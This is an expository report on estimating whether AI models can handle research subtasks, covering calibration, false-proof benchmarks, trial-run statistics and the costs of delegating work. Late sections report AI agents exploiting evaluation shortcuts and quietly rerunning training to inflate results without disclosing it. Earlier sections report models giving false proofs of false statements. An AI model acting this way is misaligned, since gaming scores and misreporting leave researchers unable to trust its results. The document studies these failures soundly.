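| true growth rate | none for any r | probably concept | under 5% |

The percentages are guesses, but some are based on measured results. The 50% is based on GPT-6 Astra finding the disproof for r = 1 in two of four attempts, and the last row reflects the model's 3% score on the Erdős benchmark. A researcher without such figures for her own kind of problem can start from the measured success rate on the most similar group of problems and adjust it up or down.

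The simple construction and the lower bound are both easy, because the method for each is standard. The construction is an example and the lower bound is a general theorem, so Gowers's observation that examples suit machines would favour the construction. But whether a subtask calls for an example matters most when nobody knows the method.

It also matters whether Lean has the right definitions and whether anyone can check the answer. All five pieces concern sums of whole numbers, which Lean can express directly. But in the test by Khaitan and colleagues, Lean's library lacked several basic notions of geometric analysis, such as mean-curvature flow. The formal proofs of the harder results therefore assume some geometric facts, which a specialist has to check separately. For the table of small cases, a program can quickly confirm that a given set works, but confirming that no smaller N works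 requires repeating the whole search.

### How well a model predicts its own success

Khaitan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such estimates, in which the model made the forecasts. On August 12, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability. It then worked on them until September 1. Khaitan and colleagues removed the faulty statements and the already solved problems, which left 87.

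| Probability the model gave | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The forecasts added up to about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Khaitan and colleagues scored the forecasts by their average squared difference from the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting 10% would have scored 0.093.

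The order of the forecasts was more useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above and five of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only nine successes, the true figure could be anywhere from barely above 50% to about 90%. The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

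The model's typical mistake was to treat a plausible reduction as a proof. It rated one problem about minimal surfaces at 90%, reduced it to a set of inequalities, and could not prove them. People make the same mistake. Splitting a problem into pieces helps guard against it, because the inequalities would have appeared as a separate piece with no known method of proof.

### How well experts predict it

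Experts also tend to rank problems correctly by how hard they are for models. Epoch AI put problems from three 2025 school competitions on a common scale, using ratings from a training company and a coach of the US olympiad team. Models of that year solved more than 95% of the problems rated 5 or lower, and GPT-5 solved 69% of those rated 6. The models never solved the three hardest problems, which were rated 9. On FrontierMath, models also solved questions more often in the tiers that mathematicians had rated easier.

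A rating is much less informative for a single problem. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described one FrontierMath problem as easy and very standard, although o3-mini had failed on it. Bloom picked the conjectures for the Erdős benchmark from 652 open problems and expected that any solution would very probably contain important new ideas. That judgement held up well for the group as a whole, since four of the five models solved none of the conjectures. But GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 on every attempt, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom describe as elementary.

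Bloom's experience suggests also asking how much work people have already put into a subtask. Mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on, and straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. A lemma that only its author has thought about is more like those problems than like the 68.

One model's results on a problem are a good guide to another's. When Epoch AI collected its runs on FrontierMath in October 2025, models had solved 165 questions, 140 of them in at least two of six groups of runs. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system there that could search the web, which solved 14 questions that no other system solved. A researcher should therefore raise their estimate of a model's chance of success when it can look things up, especially if the subtask depends on obscure results.

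Forecasts of overall progress have been less accurate than these rankings, and most have been too low. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score of 2025 was close, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes experts who gave even odds that models would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and the writer Benjamin Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. By September 2026 models had reached 94%. These figures may not all cover exactly the same questions, but that can't explain so large a gap. In October, Todd concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that forecasters with the best records on world events had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

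Mathematicians have also misjudged what AI can do. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that after a discussion he started in March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI producing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and that he had conceded by August 2026.

When asked whether it would succeed, a model answered yes far too often, while people underestimated future models. A researcher whose view of what models can do is a year old is therefore probably too pessimistic, but if she asks the model itself, the answer will be much too optimistic.

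Estimates also go out of date suddenly. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a mathematician predicts that each new model will bring a batch of open problems within reach, followed by a long quiet period. It makes sense to redo an estimate when a new model appears rather than every week.

No published study seems to have asked mathematicians to predict, lemma by lemma, what a particular model would prove. Such a study would take little extra work, because the contributors to First Proof already know their own proofs and try the problems on models beforehand. Each could write down a probability before the official test. A batch of ten problems would be too small to show much, but a collection of 100, the size of the Leipzig benchmark, would show whether specialists rank problems better than the models do.

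## What do trial runs show about a subtask?

Researchers can cheaply test their estimate of how familiar a subtask is by running the model on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports average costs of about $1 per problem for GPT-6.1 Sol and about $4 for Claude Opus 5.5 on questions drawn from new research papers. The results are harder to interpret. A model can fail because the subtask is new to it, hard or unclearly worded, or because of bad luck.

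### Counting successes

If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. By the arithmetic behind pass@k, a model with that success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. This upper limit falls to 5% after 60 straight failures and to 1% after about 300. After n straight failures, it is roughly 3/n.

When some attempts succeed, the researcher needs a range with two ends. Suppose x of n attempts succeed. She can keep every rate r that satisfies

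|x/n − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

If a model solves a subtask in 2 of 20 attempts, the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for its true success rate, runs from about 3% to 30%.

A more common formula puts the observed rate x/n under the square root in place of r, but it is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. After 20 failures it gives a range of zero width, falsely implying certainty that the model never succeeds. Dekoninck and colleagues used it for GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.5% on their August questions and got a range of 91.7% to 101.3%. The score matches 55 correct answers to 57 questions, for which the Wilson interval is 88% to 99%.

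These ranges account only for chance. Cui and colleagues found that most attempts at a problem follow a single strategy, so 20 failures may be one method failing 20 times. Each range also applies only to one model with one prompt, and a better prompt could change the rate.

Checking 20 attempted proofs of a lemma that nobody has proved is also slow, so she will learn more per hour from related problems whose answers she already knows.

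### A ladder of variants

She can order such problems from a textbook case to her own subtask. One of them should resemble the hardest questions Sun and colleagues wrote for OMEGA, where the familiar method fails.

In an invented example, a mathematician needs a lemma about covering boards with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. The boards in her paper have more and more squares missing. The textbook case is a chessboard without two opposite corners. Those corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists.

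Next she uses larger boards with other squares missing, where counting colours still settles the question. Then, to make boards where it does not, she removes the two squares next to a corner, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour, leaving the corner itself in place. A chessboard now has 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. As a control, she adds boards that can be covered, with the same size and the same number of missing squares.

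For each board, she asks the model to give a covering or prove that none exists. She runs 20 attempts at each step, each in a new conversation.

| Step | Correct out of 20 | Success rates that fit the count |
|---|---|---|
| textbook case | 20 | 86–100% |
| same method, new boards | 19 | 76–99% |
| control: equal colours, a covering exists | 17 | 64–95% |
| equal colours, no covering exists | 4 | 8–42% |
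| the lemma she needs | 0 | 0–14% |

The model can apply the colour argument to new boards. It can handle boards of the size she is using, since it found 17 coverings in the control. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop to 4. She should now read the 16 wrong answers. If most conclude that a covering must exist because the colours are equal, the model has used the old method where it no longer applies.

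She can then name a better method in the prompt, such as Hall's theorem. If there are equally many black and white squares, the theorem guarantees a covering unless some group of black squares has fewer white neighbours than members. An isolated black corner is such a group, with one member and no neighbours. If the corner is white, the same argument works with the colours swapped. If the count rises from 4 to 18 with the theorem in the prompt, the model could use the method but had not tried it, and she should rerun her lemma with the same hint. A rise from 4 to 7 could easily be chance.

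The step at which success stops suggests what to try next.

| Last step the model passed | Likely explanation | Next trial |
|---|---|---|
| none | unclear wording, or a method the model has not learned | reword the question, then add the textbook proof to the prompt |
| textbook case | the model recalled a known solution, or made slips on larger boards | use new boards of the original size, and let the model run code |
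| new boards | the model uses a method without checking its conditions | name another method |
| boards on which the usual method fails | the lemma needs a further idea, or is just longer | try the lemma with two missing squares, then three, and so on |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. If each extra missing square adds a few steps, and the model completes each added set of steps correctly 90% of the time, its success rate will fall gradually, from 90% to 81% to 73%. A fall from 90% to zero after one more missing square looks more like a missing method. But such a fall is not conclusive, because in OMEGA the success rate on one counting problem fell to zero at the sixth level of complexity although the method stayed the same.

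The ladder can also mislead if its lower steps are too well known. Puzzle books contain many versions of the chessboard problem, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably pass the first four steps of this example. The researcher should make up her own variants, and the step just below her lemma should differ from it in as few ways as possible.

### Asking for a proof of something false

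The same trials can show whether the model will "prove" a false lemma. The mathematician could ask it to prove that a chessboard can still be covered with dominoes after she removes any two black and any two white squares. This is false because the removed squares can isolate a corner. For comparison, she could ask it to prove the true version, in which she removes any one black and any one white square. Ralph Gomory proved that a covering always exists in that case.

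Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's false claim. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured it in *BrokenMath* by having a model rewrite 2025 competition problems as plausible false statements, which a former olympiad medallist checked and refined. They then asked eleven models to prove the resulting 501 statements. GPT-5 did best, giving false proofs for 28.5% of them, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek V3.1.

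The mistakes in such proofs can be basic. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded proofs of university-level problems, a few of which asked for proofs of false statements. To prove one of these statements, OpenAI's o3-deep-research claimed that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in x and y consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. Algebra students learn early on that this is false. The polynomials with no constant term are a counterexample.

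The best models have since improved a lot. Dekoninck and colleagues run a harder test called BrokenArXiv, whose false statements are now mostly conjectures that a recent paper has refuted. GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 answers to the August 2026 set. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate of false proofs below 1.8%, but they include repeated attempts at the same statements, so the true upper limit is higher.

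Other current models do much worse. An answer to BrokenArXiv earns 3 points for identifying the statement as false, 2 for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, 1 for changing it without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it as given. A model that always admitted failure would therefore score 66.7%.

| Model | August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
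| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| *always admitting failure* | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon's score of 39.8% means an average of about 1.2 points per answer. If f is the share of its answers that earned 0 or 1 point, the rest earned at least 2, so the average is at least 2 × (1 − f) and f is at least 40%. This means that in October, at least two in five of its answers gave a supposed proof of the false statement or of an altered version of it.

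A model that calls every statement false gets a perfect score on a test that contains only false statements. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model to judge whether mathematical statements are true. On a set of false statements, its score rose from 40% to 87%. On a balanced set, it called 79% of the false statements false, but also 51.5% of the true ones. At those rates, if one in ten of a researcher's lemmas were false, only about one in seven of the lemmas the model called false would actually be false.

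They also showed the model pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. The model gave the two statements different verdicts for 41% of the pairs, and in those cases it was right 84% of the time. A researcher can do the same by submitting her lemma and a similar false statement in separate conversations, and trusting the verdicts only if they differ.

Dekoninck and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving GPT-6.1 Sol two attempts at each of 53 true statements and the corresponding false statements.

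| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| admits an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| rejects the statement | 2 | 55 |

Suppose the researcher thinks her lemma is equally likely to be true or false. If GPT-6.1 Sol claims a proof, these figures put the chance that the lemma is true at about 97%. If it rejects the lemma, the chance is about 4%. If it labels its proof incomplete, the chance is 41%, so she learns very little. A claimed proof can contain gaps even when the lemma is true.

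The prompt also affects the result. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.1 to check each problem's correctness before solving it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points. Some weaker models also did worse when the conversation presented the false theorem as their own, which is another reason to start each trial in a new conversation.

False proofs are more common on hard problems. GPT-5 gave a false proof for 20.8% of the false versions of proof problems that it could solve in their original form, and for 47.2% of the false versions of problems that it could not. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 32.2% and 54.8%. If a model "proves" a false version of a lemma, the researcher should therefore not trust its proofs in that area, but the false proof doesn't show that the lemma is unlike the model's training data.

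### When answers agree

If ten attempts give the same answer, how much to trust it depends on how their errors are related. Suppose three models each answer 60% of some type of question correctly. If their errors are independent and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten values, all three are right 21.6% of the time and agree on the same wrong value only 0.06% of the time, so a shared answer is almost certainly correct. But if all three fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answer each time, they will always agree, and the shared answer will be right only 60% of the time.

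One of Dekoninck and colleagues' questions is close to the second case. In a network of one-way links where each point has at most four links, what is the smallest fraction of the points that is always enough to remove so that no loops remain? The answer is 3/7, but 89.6% of the attempts, by several different models, gave 2/5, which is the value for a network of five points that are all linked to each other. Getting 3/7 requires a particular symmetric network of seven points.

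The models justified the same wrong answer, 2/5, in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash often credited it to a 1988 theorem by a real graph theorist, who did not prove it. Gemini 3 Pro derived it from an unrelated famous conjecture, and GPT-5.2 usually presented it as well known. A researcher who saw all three models give 2/5 for different reasons might have taken that as confirmation. Majority voting would also have failed. Even the attempts that gave 3/7 did not prove that it is always enough.

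Models also share errors because they have read the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol's four clear mistakes in the table above, two on each side, all concern the same question, and each relied on a 1996 theorem that a recent paper had refuted with a counterexample. Asking the question again would only have produced the same mistake. Models can share errors on simple statements too. In a small pilot with eight models, *FormInv* (2026) found that several accepted the claim that two sets A and B must be equal if their overlap is A. The claim is false whenever A is only part of B.

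The same problem arises when models check each other's proofs. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent reviewed a number theory proof for 12 rounds without finding an error. His own group's program, OSVerify, found one, even though it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Being told to look for errors seems to have helped more than having additional models review the proof.

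The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a similar practice in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks what is wrong with it. He finds their objections useful but does not count their agreement as independent confirmation. Disagreement is strong evidence of a problem, because two incompatible answers can't both be right.

### Stated confidence

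Khaitan and colleagues collected confidence forecasts from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra before it tried the problems, and the forecasts were far too high. Newer models' confidence reports after an attempt look much more reliable. On the August research questions, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented every one as a guess.

An answer that GPT-6 Astra does not mark as a guess is therefore very likely correct. A researcher still cannot tell how to treat the guesses, because Dekoninck and colleagues do not report how many correct answers the model also marked as guesses. If it marked half of its correct answers that way, she would still have to check many correct answers.

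Numerical confidence was less useful in older and smaller models. Petrov and colleagues took 16 answers to each false statement from two Qwen models and chose the one for which the model reported the highest or lowest confidence. Choosing the larger model's least confident answer gave the best result, a 6.4-point fall in false proofs. The other choices barely helped or led to more false proofs.

Neither result shows how well a current model's stated percentages match its accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics. A researcher can test this in her own field by asking the model for the percentage chance that each of its answers on the ladder is right, since she already knows the correct answers. If only five of the 20 answers it rated at 90% are correct, she can ignore its ratings on the lemma. Accurate ratings on the lower steps are only weak evidence that its ratings on the lemma will be accurate,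 since a model may be well calibrated on familiar problems and overconfident on new ones.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's internal states can also use them to look for unfamiliar problems. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A detector can learn what hidden states look like on familiar problems and flag problems where they look different.

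The simplest detectors compare texts by the distance between such lists of numbers, but this works badly for mathematics. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 2 + 3 + 4 was closer to x² × y³ × x⁴ than to 8 − 0 + 9 by the usual measure of similarity. Answers are even harder to tell apart, because a simple sum and an integral can both have the answer 4.

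They therefore measured how the numbers change from layer to layer. First, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on 360 simple arithmetic word problems. For each layer l, they recorded the average and spread of the hidden states on these familiar problems. A new problem then gets a distance d_l at each layer, which measures how far its hidden state lies from the familiar average relative to the spread. The final score for a model with L layers is the average change in this distance:

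S = (|d₁ − d₀| + |d₂ − d₁| + … + |d_L − d_(L−1)|) / L.

On familiar problems, the hidden states largely settled down in the later layers. On the others they kept changing, which gave higher scores.

On its own test, the detector gave a random unfamiliar problem a higher score than a random familiar one 98.8% of the time when the unfamiliar problem came from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 92.6% of the time when it came from other sets of school word problems. The best older method reached about 60% on the second comparison, where guessing would give 50%.

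The false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar school problems, the detector also had to flag 28% of the familiar ones. If ten of a researcher's 100 subtasks were unfamiliar, the detector would flag about 35, and only nine or ten of those would actually be unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues also counted a set of problems as out-of-distribution if it was beyond the original model's ability. A high score could therefore mean that a problem was unlike the training examples, too hard, or both. The scores correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with whether the model's answer was correct.

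Such methods have proved hard to extend in later work. Petrov and colleagues tried a confidence measure that requires access to the model's parameters and found that it did not help against false proofs. For a large commercial model, it is also unclear which examples should count as familiar. Sorting a model's attempts by strategy, as Cui and colleagues did with hidden states, may be more useful than a novelty score to someone deciding whether to keep trying, because it can show that 20 failures all used the same approach. But ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude can't use any of these methods, because the companies don't share the models' hidden states.

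### Reading the reasoning

A model's chain of thought may show how it tried to solve a problem. Sun and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to OMEGA's matrix rank questions, which Gaussian elimination solves step by step. They split each chain of thought at its line breaks and had o4-mini label each piece as a calculation, a guess about the answer or something else. Calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level but less than 40% at the seventh, where guesses accounted for much of the difference.

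Arithmetic errors don't explain this, because the calculations the model did carry out were *more* accurate at the harder levels. It seems to have stopped using a method that it could execute correctly. The method was familiar, and only the size of the matrix was a problem. A researcher who sees a model start to guess on a subtask should therefore first check whether the calculation has become too long and, if so, let the model run code.

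The length of the reasoning is another clue. On OMEGA, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones at every level of complexity. But for some kinds of problem, the answers became shorter again at the hardest levels, where the model stopped working systematically. A short answer can therefore mean that the subtask was either easy or too hard for the model.

This evidence comes only from the wrong answers of one early-2025 model, so it doesn't show whether the model also guessed more often when it was right. Training can change the habit. In Maniparambil and colleagues' experiment, training on logic puzzles made guesses rarer. GPT-6 Astra evidently still guesses on some research questions, since it labels its guesses, but the labels don't show whether it calculates less as problems grow. Outsiders could not have repeated the analysis even on o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI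 hides their reasoning. Researchers can read the reasoning of open models such as DeepSeek's and do a rough version of the count.

### Is the subtask new or just hard?

Most of these signals reflect difficulty, whatever its cause. Success rates fall on long familiar calculations as well as on unfamiliar problems. False proofs are more common wherever the original problem is beyond the model, and the 2024 detector included difficulty in its definition of new. Guesses increase when a familiar method becomes tedious. Agreement and stated confidence are at best evidence about whether an answer is right, not whether the problem is new. The model can be right about something new and wrong about something it has seen many times, as with the theorem from 1996.

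To find out which obstacle caused a failure, the researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the model then succeeds. If it succeeds once it can run code, the obstacle was probably the amount of calculation. If it succeeds once the prompt names a method, the obstacle was finding the method. Likewise, the control boards in the domino example keep the size fixed and change only whether the usual argument is enough. A larger budget is less informative, because the model can use extra time both to calculate more carefully and to look for a different method.

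A successful hint doesn't show whether the method was absent from the training data or present but not tried by the model. This hardly matters for planning the next run, since the researcher will put the method in the prompt either way. The test doesn't work when the subtask needs a concept that nobody has thought of yet, because she has nothing to put in the prompt. She will only see the model pass every lower step and keep failing on the last one, which would also happen if the lemma were just very long, or false.

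## What does it cost a researcher to misjudge a subtask?

If a researcher gives a model a subtask it can't solve, she loses the time spent checking the result, and much more if she builds on a wrong answer. She also loses time when she does a subtask herself that the model could have solved. Once she has roughly estimated the model's chance of success from trial runs, she can compare how many hours she risks losing with each choice.

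### The delegation calculation

Suppose the model succeeds with probability p, and a correct answer saves the researcher S hours. She spends C hours checking whatever comes back. If the answer is wrong, she fails to notice with probability u, and the mistake then costs her L hours. Her expected gain from delegating is

p × S − C − (1 − p) × u × L.

Suppose a model proves a familiar lemma 60% of the time. A correct proof saves a researcher ten hours, and checking each attempt takes her an hour. She misses one error in ten, and each time she does, she loses 20 hours to work built on a false lemma. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.2 hours.

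Suppose instead that the subtask needs a new kind of argument, the model has a 5% chance of success, and there is no formal check. The researcher spends three hours reading the proof and misses 30% of the errors. When she misses one, she loses 40 hours because she notices it later. Her expected result is 0.05 × 10 − 3 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 40 = −13.9 hours. But if the model has to write the proof in Lean, Lean rejects any wrong proof, and she only spends 12 minutes checking that the formal statement means what she intended. Her expected gain is then 0.05 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.3 hours.

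Setting the expected gain to zero gives the chance of success at which delegating breaks even:

p = (C + u × L) / (S + u × L).

| Subtask | Chance of success | Expected gain in hours | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar lemma, checked by hand | 60% | +4.2 | 25% |
| new argument, checked by hand | 5% | −13.9 | 68% |
| new argument, proof checker | 5% | +0.3 | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but the break-even chances show when a good estimate matters. With a proof checker, she can try delegating almost any subtask. In 100 attempts like the one in the bottom row, she would expect five proofs and a net gain of 30 hours. Without the checker, delegating the new argument would lose her time even if the model succeeded in 60% of attempts.

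Misjudging a subtask also affects how carefully a researcher reads the answer. Suppose she mistakes a new lemma for a familiar one and spends an hour checking the model's proof. If the model has only a 5% chance of proving the lemma correctly, and she misses 30% of the errors because she doesn't expect that kind of argument, she loses 6.2 hours on average instead of gaining 4.2.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the model. A gain of 0.3 hours easily covers a run that costs a few dollars, but not the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed for their Erdős problems, unless a solution is worth far more than ten hours. The gain also disappears if checking the formal statement takes more than half an hour.

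The chance of missing an error is the hardest quantity to estimate. Liu reports that OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were released unverified. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts for a sign error and revised fourteen others, a total of 2.4%. But when Liu's group ran its checking program on 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in all of them. Those 11 may not be typical, and some of the mistakes may be easy to repair, but the true share of manuscripts with errors is probably far above 2.4%.

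### What mathematicians delegate

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, measured how much AI use mathematicians disclose. They collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026, and had GPT-5.6 Terra extract any statements about AI. The share of papers that disclosed AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. The share that disclosed substantive use rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Use counted as substantive if AI contributed to the mathematics and not just to the writing, coding or literature search.

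| Disclosed use of AI | Share of papers, March | Share of papers, August |
|---|---|---|
| language and formatting | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| code and computation | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| literature and references | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| constructing proofs | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| formalising or verifying | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| formulating problems | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Proof construction grew fastest, about tenfold in five months. Part of that growth may reflect a greater willingness to disclose the use of language models, and authors who hide their use aren't counted. Jin and colleagues are still checking the model's labels by hand.

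Over the whole period, 1,225 papers reported that AI helped to construct a proof, and 427 reported that it helped with formalising or verifying. So at least 798 papers reported using AI for proofs but not for checking them. Most of these teams presumably checked by hand. By the calculation above, that makes sense for familiar arguments but is risky for new ones.

Substantive use varied widely by field, appearing in 13.1% of papers in metric geometry and 11.7% in combinatorics, but only 2.2% in partial differential equations and 1.9% in numerical analysis. Jin and colleagues can't tell whether these differences reflect the models' abilities, the customs of each field or the tastes of early users. In the essay *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, says he thinks AI tools work best where an explicit local goal lets the user test, compare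 or reject each candidate. This may be one reason for the differences, since combinatorics has many such problems, and a program can often check a finite arrangement of points or lines directly.

Guo recommends repeated, adversarial and independent checking of whatever a model returns. This can save more time than it takes. If three more hours on the new argument reduced the chance of missing an error from 30% to 5%, the expected loss would fall from 13.9 hours to 7.4. Liu warns mathematicians against producing results in areas they don't understand, because a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. So a subtask that is familiar to the model can still be a bad one to delegate if it is unfamiliar to the researcher.

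Liu also asks mathematicians not to use AI to finish work that someone else has announced in a seminar or shared privately. The formula includes only the researcher's own hours, so it leaves out this harm to other people.

### Keeping back work that a model can do

*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes a test that Ronnie Cheng ran in the summer of 2026. He had just completed a paper on matroids by himself and, before releasing it, gave the problem to the agent system Danus to see whether a model could have done the work. Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to his. According to Liu, who took part in the test, this took about five days, and GPT-5.5 Pro had not solved the problem by itself. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary chat window would have concluded that the problem was too hard for the models of the time.

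Staying with an older model is a milder form of the same mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active time to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This was a single task with an easily measured goal, so the speedup of about 1.8 times may not apply to proving lemmas.

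A researcher who keeps a subtask that a model could do is less likely to correct the mistake than one who delegates a subtask that it can't. A failed attempt leaves a wrong proof and some wasted hours, but a task that she never delegates leaves no evidence that the model could have done it. If she keeps a file of formal statements that earlier models failed to prove, she can run each new model on all of them. This takes her almost no time because she has already checked the statements.

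### Research on AI itself

A program can check some AI research automatically by measuring a system's speed or accuracy. Much of the research has no such check, which makes AI a useful field to compare with mathematics.

Where a program can measure success, models do well, mostly by combining known methods. In one test, models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR, a standard collection of small pictures, as quickly as possible. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable's best run took 1.828 seconds, against a record of 1.978. Fable used progressive resizing, which trains on smaller pictures first. The technique was common in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger collection, but nobody had used it in the CIFAR ones. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) found that, on a wider set of tasks, agents occasionally matched or beat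 the best human methods, but not reliably, and most of their designs recombined choices from earlier human work.

A measured score is a weaker check than a proof checker, because a model can sometimes raise it without solving the problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents and found that 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. In the full set, 111 added several established techniques to a standard approach, and only three still counted as novel after manual review.

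Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could discover a training method without having seen the paper that introduced it (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

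Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without correcting for its method's much slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky variation. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model made this clear in its write-up, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. This increased two terms in the formula, the checking time and the chance of missing an error.

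The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. This contamination, which would usually spoil a test, showed how models perform when the method is familiar. Astra did best, using a method based on part of the published one, which it did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Knowing a method therefore helps, but a model may still fail to implement it well.

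### Questions without a precise statement

An agent's ability to choose experiments that would answer a question is harder to test than its ability to improve a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent, the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

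Human reviewers gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering, including debugging its equipment and running hundreds of experiments, but its judgement was much weaker. On one question it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On both, it tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were bad, and ended with more than half of its model budget unspent. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It seems to have lacked what Gowers calls a "nose" for promising directions.

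GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways when one question was repeated with it. The sample is still tiny, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the scores were so low that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome.

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but it didn't. Ten of twelve expected it to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and they were right. These experts judged the open-ended part well, but they would not have given the agent engineering work that it could do.

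One of the two questions came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who study the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. A reviewer complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the character traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular, and no program could have caught either problem. But one of the agent's findings interested the reviewers. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly in general, but fine-tuning it only on the style of such answers did not.

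Much safety research is a poor candidate for delegating whole. Suppose a team asks an agent whether a method for detecting dangerous behaviour works. A correct answer saves 100 hours, checking takes 20, the team misses 30% of errors, and a missed error wastes 400 hours. Delegating then saves time on average only if the agent has more than about a 64% chance of being right. If a company relies on the method, a missed error may do far more harm than wasting hours. The team can still delegate the parts that have a precise statement, such as building a data set or reproducing a known result, and choose the experiments itself. The same applies to a mathematician looking for the right definition.

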